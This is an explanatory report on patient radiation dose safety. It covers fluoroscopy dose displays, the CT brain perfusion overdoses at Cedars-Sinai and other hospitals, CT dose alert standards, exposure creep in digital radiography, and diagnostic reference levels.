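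The FDA asked hospitals to note skin doses in patients' records, and in 1995 suggested doing so for any procedure that might reach 1 Gy. It wanted manufacturers to build in dose monitors but at first had no plans to require them, according to The Gray Sheet's *Fluoroscopy X-Ray Equipment Dose Monitors Recommended by FDA*. Under the 2005 rule, machines made since June 2006 must show the operator the current air kerma rate and the procedure's cumulative air kerma. They must also keep the last image on screen when the beam stops, so the doctor can study it without further exposure. A signal sounds after every five minutes of beam time but does not stop the beam.

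The cumulative figure is only a rough guide to the skin dose. The rule lets it differ from the true value by 35%, so when it reads 5 Gy, the true value can be anywhere from 3.7 to 7.7 Gy. It also adds up the radiation at a point fixed relative to the machine, wherever the beam enters the patient. If the doctor changes the angle of the machine's arm, the figure keeps rising even though a different patch of skin is now receiving the dose.

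Professional bodies have attached duties to these figures. The American College of Radiology's *Technical Standard for Management of the Use of Radiation in Fluoroscopic Procedures* defines a "substantial radiation dose level", typically 5 Gy of cumulative air kerma. Above it, the hospital should tell the patient what skin changes to look for and arrange follow-up. NCRP requires the doctor to write a note justifying the dose and to remain responsible for follow-up for at least a year. It also says every facility should have a process for reviewing patients' doses. The college requires a quality review of any known skin reaction as severe as weeping skin. The level works like the alerts on CT scanners, except that the beam is unaffected at 5 Gy and the operator does not have to press anything to continue.

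### Why nothing stops the beam

Engineers could easily build a circuit that cuts off the X-rays at 5 Gy, but the doctor would then lose sight of the catheter. If this happened while a balloon was blocking a coronary artery, or while the doctor was releasing material to seal a vessel in the brain, it could kill the patient. A dose of 5 Gy might cause a rash or hair loss, and often causes neither. Shope noted that these procedures are often the only treatment available for a life-threatening condition, so abandoning one halfway may leave the patient without any treatment.

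The interlocks that the Therac-25 needed did not raise this problem, because when a treatment accelerator shuts down, the patient can usually have the rest of the dose another day. During a catheter procedure, shutting off the X-rays may be the most dangerous thing to do. NCRP even forbids door interlocks that interrupt X-ray production at the entrances to these rooms, although they would protect anyone who walked in.

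A fixed cutoff would also stop the wrong procedures. *Unintended and Accidental Exposures, Significant Dose Events and Trigger Levels* describes skin injuries at a displayed 5 Gy as rare in heart and body procedures, partly because the beam moves. A cutoff at 5 Gy would interrupt many procedures in which the patient's skin was in no danger. Raising it to 15 Gy would avoid most of those interruptions but permit serious burns. The right time to stop depends on the dose to the most exposed patch of skin and how close the doctor is to finishing, and the displayed total shows neither.

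### Relying on the doctor to notice

The alternative is to rely on a busy doctor to watch a number while also watching the catheter. The signal sounds 24 times in a procedure with two hours of beam time. When the FDA revised the rule, a manufacturers' association wanted to remove the signal because it might be distracting, and another commenter predicted that users would ignore a one-second tone. The FDA kept the signal because the doctors who used the machines wanted it. The agency had also learned that many users didn't know when a high-dose mode was on or how it affected the output.

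NCRP makes the doctor responsible for ensuring that the dose is monitored continuously, so a colleague can watch the total and call it out. The doctor can then narrow the beam, change its angle, rely more on the held image, or decide that the remaining work is worth a burn. Designers could also add a pause that the operator can override at once with the pedal. This would remove most of the danger of a full stop, but operators might learn to override it without thinking, as Therac-25 operators did with the P key.

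It is hard to say how often attention fails. Padovani and colleagues, cited in *Radiation-Induced Noncancer Risks in Interventional Cardiology*, reported skin injuries in fewer than 0.03% of patients after heart procedures. Guesnier-Dopagne and colleagues had dermatologists systematically examine patients whose doses had exceeded trigger levels, and found acute skin damage in about 9% and chronic damage in about 20%. These patients had received much higher doses, so the rates aren't comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary follow-up misses injuries. However, Maccia and colleagues followed patients with displayed total doses above 7 Gy and found no skin injury lasting more than a year.

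PSQH's *Improving Safety and Reducing Harm from Fluoroscopy* argues that these injuries are usually preventable and that regulators should require every hospital to run a fluoroscopy safety programme. In *Managing High-Dose Fluoroscopically Guided Interventional Procedures*, Balter accepts that some injuries are unavoidable but thinks none should surprise the doctor or the patient.

A better display would help with either aim. *Radiation‐Induced Cutaneous Tissue Reactions in Neurointerventional Procedures*, a 2026 review, found the evidence too dependent on case reports to give a reliable injury rate. It recommends recording every patient's peak skin dose. Software that maps dose across the skin now makes this possible at little extra cost.

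## CT brain perfusion scans: eight times the expected dose with permitted settings

Fluoroscopy machines add up the dose during a procedure, while a CT scanner displays an estimate of the dose before the scan begins, when the operator can still change the settings without interrupting anything. Yet for 18 months, a scanner at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles gave stroke patients up to eight times the expected dose in brain perfusion scans, and nobody acted on the displayed estimate.

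Doctors use CT brain perfusion scans to see which parts of the brain a stroke has put at risk and to decide whether removing the clot would help. Staff inject iodine, which shows up clearly on X-rays, and the scanner repeatedly images the same few centimetres of the head for 45 to 60 seconds as the iodine flows through.

### Patients with patchy hair loss

In October 2009, the FDA announced that 206 patients at one hospital had received 3 to 4 Gy to the head, when the expected maximum was 0.5 Gy (Casey, *FDA issues radiation alert after CT brain perfusion overexposure*, 2009). The hospital, Cedars-Sinai, had changed its perfusion protocol in February 2008 and learned of the problem in August 2009, when a stroke patient reported that his hair was falling out in patches.

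When the hospital contacted the other patients, it found that about 80 of the 206 had lost hair too. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Hospital error in plain sight*, many had told their own doctors, but apparently none of those doctors connected the hair loss with the scan. Diagnostic Imaging reported that 56 patients had the lenses of their eyes directly in the beam, which raises the risk of cataracts.

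David Brenner, a radiation scientist at Columbia University, estimated that each overdose carried a 1-in-600 risk of a brain tumour. For 206 patients with one scan each, that is about 0.3 expected tumours in total. The median patient was 70 and more likely to die of something else first. If the dose had been three times the expected dose instead of six to eight times, it would have stayed below the usual threshold for hair loss, and the hospital might never have found out.

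Inspectors then found overdoses elsewhere. By October 2010, the FDA knew of about 385 patients at six hospitals (*Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans*, 2010). The New York Times counted more than 400 patients at eight hospitals (*After Stroke Scans, Patients Face Serious Health Risks*, 2010). Cedars-Sinai's own count had risen to 269. An FDA official told the newspaper that the full extent might never be known, because the rules were unclear about which overdoses hospitals had to report (*F.D.A. Urges Two Steps for Safer CT Scans*, 2010).

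### How a dose-saving function raised the dose

The hospital's public explanation was short. It had wanted more useful data on blood flow, and there had been "a misunderstanding about an embedded default setting applied by the machine", as the Los Angeles Times quoted it in *Hospital error leads to 206 radiation overdoses*. The New York Times investigation added that Cedars-Sinai and a second hospital, Glendale Adventist, had used automatic exposure control (AEC) with certain image-clarity settings, and that AEC had then raised the dose. Combined with the FDA's later advice on AEC, these accounts suggest the following sequence:

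1. The hospital replaced the perfusion protocol that came with the scanner with its own version.
2. The new version used AEC, whereas perfusion protocols normally fix the tube current.
3. AEC came with default values for its image-quality target and related settings, and nobody adapted them to a perfusion scan.
4. The target demanded clearer images than the scan needed, so AEC raised the current to reach it.
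5. The scanner stored the protocol and applied it to every perfusion patient from then on.

A modest error in the noise target would be enough to cause the entire overdose. Noise falls with the square root of mAs, so a target of roughly a third of the necessary noise raises the dose about eightfold (√8 ≈ 2.8). *Custom CT protocol exposes Cedars-Sinai patients to excessive dose* (Brice, 2009) reports that radiologists guessed at the time that the hospital had also raised the tube voltage to 120 or 140 kV. Under the quadratic rule, where dose rises with the square of the voltage, going from the usual 80 kV to 140 kV multiplies the dose by about three, so voltage alone could not explain a factor of eight.

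AEC lowers the radiation dose when it can reduce the current for thinner parts of the body. A perfusion scan stays on one part of the head, so AEC can do little to lower the dose. GE Healthcare, which made the scanner, said the function had "limited utility" for perfusion, according to a Times passage reproduced in Respectful Insolence's *Unforgivable medical errors, revisited* (2010). Cedars-Sinai replied that GE's trainers had never mentioned this "counterintuitive" behaviour, and that the manuals did not cover the function's limited value for perfusion scans.

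With a fixed current, the operator chooses the dose and accepts the resulting noise, whereas with AEC the operator chooses a target noise level and the scanner adjusts the dose to meet it. Someone who switches to AEC without checking the target therefore gives up direct control of the dose, even though AEC is meant to reduce it.

Perfusion scans can tolerate noise because doctors use them to follow the iodine, not to study fine anatomy. Michael Lev, a neuroradiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Brice that the settings should make the iodine stand out as clearly as possible, and a low voltage helps with that. He gave the standard settings as 80 kV and 200 mAs. The full stroke examination may also include an ordinary head scan to check for bleeding, and that scan needs a better image. In its *Letter to the Medical Imaging Technology Alliance Regarding CT Recommendations* (2010),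 addressed to the scanner makers' trade group, the FDA said staff might copy settings from the ordinary scan into the perfusion scan by mistake.

Repetition makes that mistake serious. If the scanner images the same slab 50 times at 10 mGy each time, the total is 500 mGy. At 80 mGy each time, the level at which AAPM suggests that the scanner should warn the operator about an adult head scan, the total is 4,000 mGy. This example is invented and ignores the difference between the displayed index and skin dose, but its totals are close to the expected dose and the overdose at Cedars-Sinai.

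In its letter, the FDA proposed changing the software so that when a user switches from a recommended fixed current to AEC, the scanner starts with values that make the highest mAs equal to the one recommended for the fixed mode. If the user changed nothing else, the patient would then get no more than the original dose.

### Better images and a familiar number

A scan with too little radiation looks grainy, and a radiologist is likely to complain. Too much makes the image clearer, so Brenner thought the error would be hard to detect from the scans. Hendee (2011), in *Patient Safety and the Medical Physicist*, attributed the perfusion overdoses partly to a desire for "appealing low-noise images". A department that judged its protocols by how the images look would have seen the new protocol as an improvement.

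Technologists should have noticed the error on the dose display. But those at another hospital, Los Angeles County-USC, had received no training in watching the dose, according to county inspectors. Geoffrey Rubin, a radiologist at Stanford, said that users can become "a little blind to these numbers". At Cedars-Sinai, which scanned about 15 perfusion patients a month, the display would also have consistently shown too high a dose, so a technologist who started after February 2008 would never have seen the normal figure there. Radiologists could have seen the dose only if the hospital stored it with the images, and even then they had little reason to look once the scan was over.

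The Therac-25's software faults depended on unlucky timing, whereas a bad protocol affects every patient scanned with it because the scanner loads the same values each time. Staff made the mistake once and the machine repeated it more than 200 times, while patients having other scans on the same machine were unaffected. An AI agent with permission to edit protocols could cause the same kind of repeated error with a single edit.

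Elliot Fishman, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins, told Diagnostic Imaging that GE and Siemens scanners already had password protection to restrict who could change master protocols, but that hospitals often left it off. The FDA now recommends that a radiologist and a physicist approve any change to a default protocol. An audit of the hospital's typical perfusion dose could also have exposed the error.

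Bad presets still affect groups of patients. *Significant incidents during X-ray exposures in humans* (Winter, Schweden and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 252 incidents reported in Germany from 2019 to 2023. In one, staff scanned the lumbar bones of 25 patients with a protocol meant for the discs between them. In a few others, automatic adjustment of current and voltage caused the excess dose, sometimes because of a sandbag used to position the patient.

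### What the FDA found, and what others alleged

The FDA inspected GE and Toshiba, which made the scanners involved, and found no violations of its laws and regulations. It concluded that the scanners did not overexpose patients when hospitals used them according to the manufacturers' specifications. It also found no evidence that the manufacturers had helped change the hospitals' protocols in a way that caused the overdoses. But it thought the companies could improve their equipment, instructions and training, and it wanted software checks against unintended high doses.

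These findings rule out a broken machine. They don't show who was to blame at each hospital, and the FDA's warning about AEC defaults was general advice to all users. Explanations for individual hospitals come from the hospitals, companies and local inspectors, mostly through the press. The table draws on the New York Times and two more Los Angeles Times articles, *Radiation overdoses found at second hospital* and *Two more hospitals report CT scan radiation overdoses*.

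| Hospital | Scanner | Patients | Dose compared with normal | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedars-Sinai | GE | 269 | Up to 8 times | Hospital: misunderstood a default setting. GE: no malfunction or defect |
| Glendale Adventist | GE | 10 at first count | 3–4 times | Hospital: new protocol, which a GE technician helped to program |
| Los Angeles County-USC | Toshiba | 2 | No figure | Hospital: used the protocol Toshiba supplied. County: technologists did not watch the dose |
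| Bakersfield Memorial | Toshiba | 16 | No figure | Hospital: followed Toshiba's guidelines strictly |
| Huntsville, Alabama | GE | Dozens | Up to 13 times | GE: hospital chose high doses for clearer images |

The statements from the two Toshiba hospitals are hard to reconcile with the FDA's conclusion that scanners used according to specification were safe. The hospitals may have departed from the specification without realising it, or the supplied protocol may have been wrong for their patients, but the public statements don't resolve this.

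Patients also sued. The Associated Press reported a negligence claim against both Cedars-Sinai and GE in *Patient Exposed to Radiation at Los Angeles Hospital Sues*. A law firm's page, *CT Scan Radiation Overdose Lawsuit Filed against GE Healthcare*, describes an Alabama suit alleging that the scanner failed to warn of excessive radiation. These are allegations by one side.

The hospital in Huntsville gave the highest doses, but regulators did not investigate at first, because the hospital said it had made no mistake. According to GE, the hospital had intended those doses. The scanner permitted the settings, and US rules set no maximum dose.

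### Why the FDA would not name a maximum

Afterward, the FDA still called it "inappropriate to designate a maximum dose, dose limit or universal optimal dose" for perfusion scans or for diagnostic imaging in general. It said a range of doses can be reasonable because the right settings depend on the patient's size, age and condition and on the scanner's design. It left the choice to imaging professionals, who are supposed to find the lowest dose that gives an adequate image.

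Instead, the agency advised each hospital to set its own alert level for perfusion scans, and suggested 1 Gy CTDIvol. Exceeding that level might call for a review by a physicist, a radiologist and a quality committee, but the FDA said not to treat it as a cutoff, since there may be good reasons to go higher.

The suggested level is about twice the usual dose. FDA's *Radiation Dose Quality Assurance* puts the threshold for temporary redness and hair loss at 2 to 5 Gy to the most exposed patch of skin. The margin is less reassuring for the eyes, because the same document notes that recent studies of cataracts are compatible with no threshold.

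An alert at 1 Gy would have flagged the 3 to 4 Gy doses at Cedars-Sinai but not a protocol that delivered 0.9 Gy, which is nearly double the usual dose and too low to cause visible injury.

### What Dose Check asks of the operator

In October 2010, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) published XR 25, or Dose Check, a standard for CT dose warnings. Each scan in an examination has its own notification value. The alert value applies to the running total of dose at one position on the body, so several scans of the same place can together trigger an alert even if each is acceptable.

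AAPM recommended a notification value of 600 mGy for brain perfusion scans and 80 mGy for other adult head scans. It deliberately set its notification values above diagnostic reference levels. About a third of Americans were obese and often needed higher doses, so with lower values, operators would have seen constant warnings and learned to ignore them.

What the operator has to enter depends on the scanner:

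- To pass a notification, GE scanners require a diagnostic reason, according to AAPM's instructions for them. On another make, the operator can click "Confirm and proceed" and leave the reason blank.
- To pass an alert, the operator must at least give a name. GE scanners also let the hospital decide who may do so.
- On a Siemens scanner, the name is mandatory and the reason optional, according to Siemens Healthineers' *Configuration and Use of CT Dose Alert* (2018). A later Siemens Healthineers guide shows a password field too, and in one operating mode a box marked "Do Not Show Again".

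A follow-up standard, which GlobalSpec summarises, requires manufacturers to preset the alert at no more than 1 Gy. It also covers what the scanner does when a user switches between fixed current and AEC, the step that probably caused the overdoses at Cedars-Sinai. Congress cut Medicare payments for scans on machines without dose alerts by 5% in 2016 and 15% from 2017, according to AuntMinnie's *CT dose alerts show important but limited utility* (2015).

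### How often the warnings appear

Howard, McCollough and colleagues (2014), in *Use of CT dose notification and alert values in routine clinical practice*, programmed AAPM's notification and alert values into five scanners at the Mayo Clinic. Among 11,384 patients scanned in 2012, about 1.2% triggered a notification and one triggered an alert. That patient was morbidly obese, and the cause was bolus tracking, in which the scanner repeatedly images one spot to detect when the injected dye arrives. The Mayo Clinic's rates may be unusually low. Vano, Loose and colleagues (2022), in *Notifications and alerts in patient dose values for computed tomography*, point out that it had new scanners and had already reviewed its protocols.

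*Challenges Associated with Effective Implementation of CT Dose Check Standards* (Dalah, Al Musfari and colleagues, 2022) describes hospitals in Dubai that used tighter notification values, set at twice the local reference levels. Notifications appeared in 4.15% of 13,037 examinations. Software that checked whole examinations afterwards flagged 7.98%, largely because the scanner checks each scan separately. For an abdominal examination, the hospitals' notification value for dose-length product (CTDIvol multiplied by the length scanned) was 1,194 mGy·cm, so four scans of 450 mGy·cm each would total 1,800 mGy·cm without triggering a notification.

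Good figures on how often operators override warnings are hard to find, partly because of how the scanners keep their logs. Under the standard, the scanner records an event when the operator goes ahead with a scan above the value. On at least one make, the scanner records nothing if the operator lowers the dose below the value. The logs can therefore miss cases in which a warning worked, and a low count could mean that operators rarely see warnings or that they usually correct the settings.

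Fixed values also work badly for some patients. Aaron Sodickson, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, found that patient size alone explained an eightfold range of dose at 120 kV. Most of the warnings in his study would have been for large patients whose doses were appropriate, while excessive doses to small patients stayed under the fixed value. He told AuntMinnie that if technologists have to ignore every alert, "they stop paying attention".

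The notification value can also be badly chosen. A protocol sheet for GE scanners, *Brain Perfusion* (2025), lists sensible perfusion settings for two models, with 80 kV, a fixed 400 mA for half a second (Lev's 200 mAs) and no noise target. The listed CTDIvol is 196 mGy, but the notification value is 80 mGy, AAPM's figure for an ordinary head scan. A scanner programmed this way would show a warning for every perfusion patient, and an operator used to dismissing it at 196 mGy might well dismiss it at 1,600 mGy.

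### For and against a hard cap

A CT scanner can calculate the dose before the beam starts, so a hard cap could block a diagnostic scan before it begins. This avoids the main objection to a cap in fluoroscopy, which is that it could leave a doctor without images in the middle of a procedure. A cap of 2 Gy on perfusion scans would have stopped the Cedars-Sinai protocol at the first patient. The Mayo Clinic had a single alert at 1 Gy among more than 11,000 patients, which suggests that a 2 Gy cap would seldom block anyone who needed the scan.

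In February 2010, the manufacturers' trade group announced a red warning screen that each hospital could configure to prevent scanning, according to AuntMinnie's *MITA unveils radiation dose warning system for CT scanners* (2010). The alert that followed in XR 25 lets an operator proceed after giving a name, unless the hospital restricts who may do so.

The strongest reason against a cap is that it could delay treatment. Lev and Wintermark, in *Open letter in response to NYT article from July 31, 2010*, stress that stroke treatment must be fast to limit permanent brain damage. If a cap blocks a scan at night and nobody on duty can fix the protocol, the wait may harm the patient more than the radiation would. A scanner could reduce this delay by offering the manufacturer's original protocol whenever a modified one is blocked.

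Some CT procedures do resemble fluoroscopy. Doctors scan repeatedly while guiding a needle or destroying a tumour with heat, and the total dose at one position can exceed any fixed value while the needle is in the patient. In an opinion article that AuntMinnie covered in *Are good intentions good enough for reducing CT dose?*, Szczykutowicz and colleagues reported that many centres switch off dose warnings for such cases because they interrupt the work. NEMA (2019) has since revised the standard to let the alert appear only once in these procedures. A cap would have to exempt these procedures, and hospitals would then need to ensure that nobody used the exempt protocols for ordinary scans.

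The FDA's argument from variation is convincing against a maximum meant to define good practice. It is weaker against a perfusion-scan ceiling set at the dose where hair starts to fall out, because neither patient size nor scanner design is likely to justify four times the usual dose. Such a ceiling would still permit a threefold excess on every patient.

If Huntsville really wanted high doses for clearer images, it could have raised its own alert value, which can be set as high as 2,000 mGy on GE scanners, or authorised its staff to continue past the alert. A cap would therefore have stopped the hospital only if somebody outside it had set the value.

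## Digital radiography: doses that drift upward with no rule broken

At Cedars-Sinai, one edit to a CT protocol raised the dose for every later stroke patient. In ordinary radiography, which takes a single flat image, doses can also rise gradually because technologists keep choosing slightly higher settings than they used a few months earlier. Each choice is within the allowed range and produces a good image. Radiologists call this exposure creep. They have known about it since David Gur described it at a European congress in 1993, according to AuntMinnie's *Study shows CR exposure creep can be slowed, but is hard to stop*.

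### Film turned black, and digital images don't

X-ray film darkens where radiation hits it. Too little radiation leaves the picture pale, and too much turns it black, as ICRP's *Managing Patient Dose in Digital Radiology* (2004) points out. Film has a maximum darkness, so heavy overexposure makes bone and soft tissue almost equally black. A technologist who badly overexposed a film saw the mistake as soon as it was developed, and usually had to take the picture again. Film therefore discouraged high doses as well as low ones, although nobody designed it to.

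Digital systems removed that check. In computed radiography (CR), a reusable plate stores the X-ray pattern and a separate reader scans it. In direct digital radiography, the detector sends the image straight to a computer. In both, software adjusts the image's brightness and contrast before anyone sees it, so an image made with four times the necessary radiation still has normal shades of grey. The only visible difference is that it has half the noise, which makes it look better than a correctly exposed one.

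As with the perfusion scans, radiologists may complain about grainy images but have no reason to object to unusually smooth ones. Technologists therefore hear about underexposure but not overexposure, and the surest way to avoid another complaint is to use a little more radiation next time. Robert Davidson, who studied the problem in Australia, told AuntMinnie that higher exposure "produces prettier pictures and avoids low quality" but does not help the radiologist make a better diagnosis. Training a policy on ratings of image quality alone would give it the same one-sided feedback.

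Seibert and colleagues (1996), in *Computed Radiography X-Ray-Exposure Trends*, observed this sequence over two years of portable chest X-rays on a new CR system. Exposures varied widely at first. After complaints about noisy films, technologists overexposed a significant number of images. An audit found the excess, and after staff training, exposures clustered more tightly in the range the radiologists wanted.

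Some of the increase was needed. Seibert and colleagues concluded that CR generally needs 1.5 to 2 times the detector exposure of a common fast film system to show subtle findings, though less is enough to check the position of a feeding tube. Complaints about noise can therefore be correct, but they lead to higher exposures until the images are comfortably smooth, and nobody complains of too little noise, which would bring exposures back down.

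### Measuring exposure when the picture doesn't show it

Manufacturers responded by displaying a number for the radiation that reached the detector. At first, each used its own scale. Fuji's S-number falls as exposure rises, while Carestream's number rises by about 300 each time the exposure doubles. In 2008, the IEC published a common scale, the exposure index (EI). *Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters, anatomy, and manufacturer* (Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and Kharita, 2026) gives the EI for a standard beam as 100 times the air kerma at the detector in microgray, so a detector that receives 2.5 microgray shows an EI of 250.

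The deviation index (DI) compares that value with the target for the examination:

DI = 10 log₁₀(EI / target EI)

If the target is 250 and the image has an EI of 500, the ratio is 2 and the DI is +3. An EI of 125 gives a DI of −3. A DI of +1 means about 26% too much exposure, and +10 means ten times the target exposure.

Mothiram, Brennan and colleagues (2013) caution in *Retrospective evaluation of exposure index (EI) values from plain radiographs* that neither index measures the dose to the patient. Both describe the radiation that comes out the far side of the body, so a large patient and a slim one can have the same EI although the large patient received far more radiation. For the same patient in the same position, though, doubling the mAs doubles both the EI and the dose. A rising average EI is therefore a good warning sign of rising doses if the patients and the other settings stay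 much the same.

### Two per cent a month

Suppose, as an illustration, that a department's exposures rise by 2% every month. They double after

n = ln 2 / ln 1.02 ≈ 35 months

| Time | Exposure compared with the start | DI, if it began at 0 | Image noise compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.02 | +0.09 | 99% |
| 1 year | 1.27 | +1.0 | 89% |
| 2 years | 1.61 | +2.1 | 79% |
| 3 years | 2.04 | +3.1 | 70% |

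Nobody could see a 1% change in noise, and the display wouldn't help much. AbuAzzah, Alrehily and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging TG‐116 and TG‐232*, analysed 38,916 examinations at a Saudi hospital on machines that report DI in steps of 0.1, which is more than one month's drift. Ordinary variation in DI was also far larger than a month's drift, with a standard deviation of 2.8 even after the researchers removed the fixed differences between types of machine and examination.

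Averages are much more sensitive. With that much variation and 1,000 images a month, the monthly mean is uncertain by only about 0.09, so a rise of 1.0 over a year would be obvious as long as the mix of patients hadn't changed. But someone has to compute the average and compare it with a fixed starting point. A technologist who compares today's image with last month's will see nothing wrong at any stage.

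A hard limit would not stop this upward drift. *Evaluation of digital radiography practice using exposure index tracking* (Scott, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports that when physicists at Cedars-Sinai calibrated an X-ray machine with plastic blocks up to 20 cm thick, no exposure took more than 4.5 mAs. The US cap on automatic exposures is 600 mAs. At an increase of 2% a month, an exposure of 4.5 mAs could double seven times over about 20 years and still be under the cap.

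### What hospitals found when they looked

The most direct evidence of gradual drift comes from *Exposure Creep in Computed Radiography* (2012), in which Gibson and Davidson tracked exposures at Flinders Medical Centre in Australia for 43 months. In the first 29 months they collected 17,678 chest images from intensive care and 69,327 examinations from the emergency department. Technologists set the exposure by hand in both departments. The hospital considered values from 1,400 to 1,800 on Carestream's exposure scale optimal and anything higher overexposed.

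Exposures in intensive care rose significantly (P = 0.023, meaning chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 2 times in 100). The share of overexposed images went from about 25% to 38% in 16 months, according to AuntMinnie. The emergency department had no significant trend (P = 0.120), so a test for drift would not have flagged it, but about 40% of its images were overexposed throughout, which was no better than intensive care at its worst.

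The two results suggest that digital detectors don't inevitably cause creep. Gibson and Davidson suspect that it occurs where technologists must judge the right exposure across a wide range of patient sizes, but their data don't test that explanation. Exposures in the emergency department may have drifted upward earlier and stopped once the images were smooth enough for everyone. That would fit one-sided feedback, but without older records it is only a guess.

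In January 2010, the hospital began recording the exposure value of each intensive-care chest X-ray in the patient's notes. These patients often need repeated X-rays, and the next technologist could check the notes to see whether the last exposure had been too high. In the following 15 months of data, exposures stopped rising but didn't fall. No comparable group of patients went without the new procedure, so something else may have stopped the rise.

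The hospital's "optimal" range was also very wide. On Carestream's logarithmic scale, going from 1,400 to 1,800 multiplies the exposure by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. A department could start at the bottom of the range, let its exposures drift upward by 2% a month for almost four years, and still have every image marked optimal. Davidson told AuntMinnie that the manufacturers' recommended ranges were too generous.

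At San Carlos University Hospital in Madrid, doses jumped when the hospital switched from film to CR. In *Transition from screen-film to digital radiography*, Vaño, Fernández and colleagues (2007) analysed 204,660 dose values and found that median doses at the patient's skin rose by 40 to 103%. Staff corrected the increase within the first year, and a programme of training and dose audits then brought doses down further, to 20 to 50% below the initial CR values. Some of the increase may have been justified, given what Seibert and colleagues found about CR's needs, but the hospital did not keep the higher doses. This study measured patient dose, whereas most of the others relied on detector exposure.

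Scott and colleagues found that exposures in one department barely changed after the target was lowered. Cedars-Sinai had converted two older X-ray rooms, in separate departments, from CR to newer detectors that needed less radiation. The target on Carestream's exposure scale fell from 1,800 to 1,600 and then, in November 2014, to 1,400. Engineers recalibrated the automatic exposure control (AEC) in both rooms on the same day. In one department, the average chest value dropped from 1,563 to 1,353. In the other, it dropped only from 1,772 to 1,730, which is about twice the exposure at the new target.

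The technologists in that second department had often bypassed AEC and used manual settings they had learned years earlier for CR. They told the physicists they preferred these settings. Recalibrating AEC could not affect those exposures. The physicists showed the department how it compared with its neighbour, gave a lecture on dose, and had a technologist help prepare monthly reports. Between March and June 2015, the median value for abdominal X-rays fell from 1,668 to 1,456, which corresponds to a cut of almost 40% in exposure. The other department is a useful comparison because it had the same detectors and the same recalibration but different staff.

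Harborview Medical Center in Seattle achieved a similar reduction. Its staff extracted S-numbers from stored images each month, posted the results beside the X-ray consoles, and had supervisors speak to technologists with many flagged examinations. AuntMinnie's *PACS data-mining technique tackles CR dose creep* reports that exposure to the imaging plates fell by 32 to 46%. Harborview's target S-number for chest images was 265 to 345, but an image counted as overexposed only below 50. *Computed Radiography Dose Data Mining and Surveillance as an ongoing Quality Assurance Improvement Process* explains that the S-number is roughly 200 divided by the exposure, so an image could have more than five times the target exposure without a flag. Comparing averages with the target probably did more to reduce exposure than the flags did.

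The evidence that feedback can lower exposure is stronger than the evidence that exposure creeps up by itself. Hospitals in three countries reduced or stopped an excess after telling staff about it, but a gradual rise has been documented and supported by a statistical test only in the intensive-care unit at Flinders. Each of these observations comes from a single hospital, and hospitals that find and fix a problem are more likely to publish, so the observations don't show how common creep is.

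### Targets, reviews and feedback

The usual remedy is to set a target for each examination, compare exposures with it regularly, and tell operators the result. Each examination needs its own target because the exposure index depends on the anatomy, the beam and the manufacturer as well as on the technologist's choices. In a position paper, ACPSEM, the Australasian medical physicists' college, recommends a target for every protocol and a yearly audit of dose and exposure index. At 2% a month, exposures would rise by 27% between yearly audits, so a busy department has good reason to check monthly, as Harborview did.

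How far an image may deviate from its target is less settled. AAPM originally published fixed bands for DI, with the best range from −1 to +1. It has since replaced them and now advises basing the limits on how much DI normally varies at each site. This should produce fewer false alarms, but it also gives wider limits to departments with erratic technique.

ICRP has made this kind of monitoring part of a larger programme for digital radiology. Its Publication 154, announced in *Publication 154 Now Available!* (2024), sets out the strategy. A companion report, Publication 160, turns the strategy into practical requirements for radiography, fluoroscopy and CT, according to *Optimisation of Radiological Protection in Digital Radiology*, a notice from AFOMP, the Asia-Oceania federation of medical physicists. Under both reports, departments progress from level D, the basic infrastructure, to level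 A, the most advanced. Publication 154 also covers how radiologists, technologists and physicists should work together, which matters because the person who can read the exposure data often isn't the person who can judge whether a noisier image would be good enough.

### When the target is wrong

A target that is too high can overexpose more patients than one technologist's bad habits, because it affects the patients of everyone who follows it. The most conscientious staff follow it most closely. Cedars-Sinai's physicists had chosen 1,600 as a cautious target for the new detectors, and lowered it after the radiologists said that images at 1,400 were acceptable. Until then, a technologist who hit the target exactly was using about 1.6 times the exposure the radiologists turned out to need, but would have received a perfect score in the monthly report.

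At the hospital that AbuAzzah and colleagues studied, the average DI was −3.1, so the typical exposure was about half its target. Only 11.3% of examinations were within ±1, and 40 of the 45 combinations of manufacturer, body region and view had an average more than 1 away from zero. Either the staff were routinely underexposing patients or many of the targets were wrong. The records didn't include radiologists' ratings of the images, so the study couldn't show which. If the images were good enough, a technologist who raised the exposure until DI reached zero would have roughly doubled the typical dose for no benefit.

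Nobody was responsible for checking the targets. Neither the manufacturers' service contracts nor the hospital's quality programme mentioned reviewing them. Staff had noticed that the index values were always far from zero, but they had no procedure for finding out why. When the index suggests a wrong exposure for nearly every image, people also stop noticing the images that really were exposed wrongly.

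AbuAzzah and colleagues propose calculating a new target from the department's own images:

new target = old target × 10^(average DI / 10)

This moves the average DI to zero. In their simulation it raised the share of examinations within ±1 from 11.3% to 34.3%, with no change to any patient's exposure. They warn against applying it blindly, because if the existing technique is poor, the new target makes it the standard. Recalculating targets can also hide drift. If exposures rise by 2% a month and the department recalculates its targets every year, the DI reaches about +1 by each review, and raising the target by 27% resets it to zero. After three years the dose has doubled, but the DI is zero again after the latest reset.

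The target therefore has to come partly from outside the department's habits. *Deriving target exposure indices for common radiography exams based on automatic exposures of flat‐field phantoms* (2026) derives targets by exposing uniform test blocks under AEC, so the measurement doesn't depend on patients or manual technique. But if AEC is set too high, the target will be too high as well. To find out whether it is set too high, a radiologist has to judge whether images made with less radiation are still good enough.

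## Diagnostic reference levels: auditing a hospital's typical dose

A department that needs an external dose target can look at the doses other hospitals use for the same examination. Diagnostic reference levels (DRLs) make this comparison a routine audit. ICRP introduced the term in 1996, and its Publication 135, by Vaño and colleagues, describes the method that the UK and Australia now follow.

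### From patients' doses to a national value

The audit has six steps:

1. A national body defines the examination by body part and, ideally, by the medical question, so that every hospital measures the same thing.
2. Each hospital collects the recorded doses of at least 20 patients, and preferably 30 for CT. With fewer than 50, it should keep to adults of roughly 60 to 80 kg, because size affects dose so strongly.
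3. The hospital takes the median of those doses.
4. The national body ranks the medians from many hospitals and sets the DRL at the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of them lie above it.
5. Each hospital compares its own median with the DRL. If the median is higher, the hospital investigates its equipment, its protocols, its operators' skills and the way it did the survey.
6. If there is no good reason for the higher doses, the hospital corrects them and measures again. The national body revises the DRL every three to five years.

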